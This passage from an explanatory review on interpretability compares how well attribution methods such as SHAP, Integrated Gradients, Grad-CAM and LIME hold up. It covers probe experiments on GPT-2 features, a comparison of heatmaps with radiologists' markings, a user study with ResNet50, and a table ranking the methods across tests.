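1. They ran GPT-2 Small, a small language model from 2019, on sentences from film reviews and recorded the 32,768 numbers that the autoencoder produced at one layer.
2. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a sentence was positive or negative.
3. They used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input to explain the probe's output.
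4. They increased 116 of the numbers one at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

When the probe was a neural network, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. The rankings also did not predict the direction of the effects. Agreement between the methods therefore overstated how accurate they were about GPT-2.

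The study is weaker evidence against SHAP itself. The methods explained the probe, but the interventions changed GPT-2, which may use the same numbers differently. In a second version, the probe was a simple weighted sum, for which SHAP's values are exact. The correlation with the size of the effects was still only 0.26, so errors in SHAP cannot have caused the low correlation.

The failure to predict direction may largely come from averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each number's signed scores over 2,000 sentences. For a weighted sum, this average equals the weight times the difference between the number's mean in those sentences and its mean in the background sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is close to 0 and its sign is mostly due to chance. The probe's weights don't have this problem, and their correlation with the measured direction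 was 0.41. SHAP's scores for individual sentences also predicted direction better than the averages did, though still weakly.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the source of the change. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, about 79% of comparisons gave a higher SHAP score to a number that had changed than to one that had not. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, the figure was 52%, barely better than guessing. They suggest that a deletion changes many numbers, each by too little to detect. All these results come from one layer of one small, old model, and they leave open whether the results hold for others.

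### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists

Doctors can mark where a disease is visible on an X-ray, which provides another kind of answer key. Saporta and colleagues created such a benchmark for chest X-rays in 2022. According to Elangovan and Ting, all seven methods tested, including Grad-CAM, were significantly worse than radiologists at locating the findings, and the gap varied by disease.

This is a good reason not to rely on such heatmaps to show a doctor where to look. But a doctor's outline shows where the disease is, which may not be the part of the image the network used. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia partly from a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays. An accurate heatmap would highlight the label and match the doctor's outline poorly, while one that always highlighted the lungs would match well and hide the fault. A poor match can therefore mean either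 that the heatmap is wrong or that the network is using the wrong part of the image, and a hospital cannot tell which from the comparison alone.

### Testing whether explanations help people

Researchers also test whether explanations help people understand a model. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), 166 graduates in information and communication technology each saw heatmaps from only one of three methods, LIME, Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation. The model was ResNet50, an image network from 2015 still common in research.

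For each of 12 kinds of object, participants saw three photographs with their heatmaps. They estimated what percentage of such photographs the network classifies correctly, then predicted which of six new photographs, shown without heatmaps, it would get right. Kares and colleagues also asked about trust and satisfaction, and calculated seven mathematical measures of heatmap quality, such as how quickly the network's confidence falls as the highest-scoring pixels are removed.

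| Result | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for new photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Mathematical measures on which it was best | 2 | 4 | 1 |

People made the best estimates and predictions with Grad-CAM, although its advantage over guided backpropagation was not significant for predictions. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, so people did not notice which heatmaps helped them more. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation tests, scored best on most of the mathematical measures.

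Several of the measures were also related to people's performance in the wrong direction. With guided backpropagation, for instance, people were worse at estimating the network's accuracy for objects whose heatmaps scored higher on one measure of fidelity. With only 12 kinds of object, such patterns could easily have other causes, but they don't support replacing user studies with mathematical measures.

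The differences between the groups were small. Because every group had heatmaps, the experiment can show that Grad-CAM was somewhat more helpful than LIME, but not that either was more helpful than having no heatmap.

Earlier studies of people's predictions in other settings had mixed results. According to Kares and colleagues, Colin and colleagues found in 2022 that Grad-CAM helped people predict one of three classifiers but not the other two. Fidelity measures did not indicate which heatmaps would be useful in that study either. In another 2022 experiment, Kim and colleagues found that people with Grad-CAM heatmaps did better than chance. Whether a heatmap helps may depend on the model as much as on the method.

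### Rankings across the tests

The table puts the main comparisons side by side. The last column lists methods from the two families that the researchers left out.

| Test | Did well | Did badly | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights and shuffled labels | plain gradient, Grad-CAM | guided backpropagation | LIME, SHAP |
| Keeping or removing pixels, ResNet50 | Integrated Gradients, especially with noise | plain gradient | LIME, SHAP |
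| Keeping or removing pixels, Swin-T | Integrated Gradients with noise | plain gradient, Integrated Gradients | LIME, SHAP |
| Planted contributions | SHAP, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients with an average reference | plain gradient, SmoothGrad | LIME |
| Finding variables with no effect | plain gradient, DeepSHAP | gradient × input | LIME |
| Planted interactions | AGOP-IxG, DeepSHAP | LIME | plain gradient |
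| People's estimates of accuracy | Grad-CAM | LIME | SHAP, Integrated Gradients |

No ranking of methods holds across all of these tests, partly because the tests have different answer keys. The plain gradient is good at finding variables that a network ignores and bad at dividing up a score, as one would expect of a measure of sensitivity. The ranking can also change between models on the same test, as it did for Integrated Gradients between ResNet50 and Swin-T.

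Larger comparisons have had the same problem. Elangovan and Ting cite a benchmark of 17 methods and 20 measures, covering 7,560 combinations, in which conflicting measures made the rankings unreliable. They also cite a study of eight methods whose ranking changed with the network, the data and how the researchers ran the test. Boggust and colleagues mention a similar finding from 2020.

Methods based on Shapley values performed most consistently on tabular data, ranking at or near the top in both sets of planted data. LIME did well only when the data came from weighted sums. For images, the evidence is mostly about gradient methods, so these tests cannot show whether LIME or SHAP would do better.
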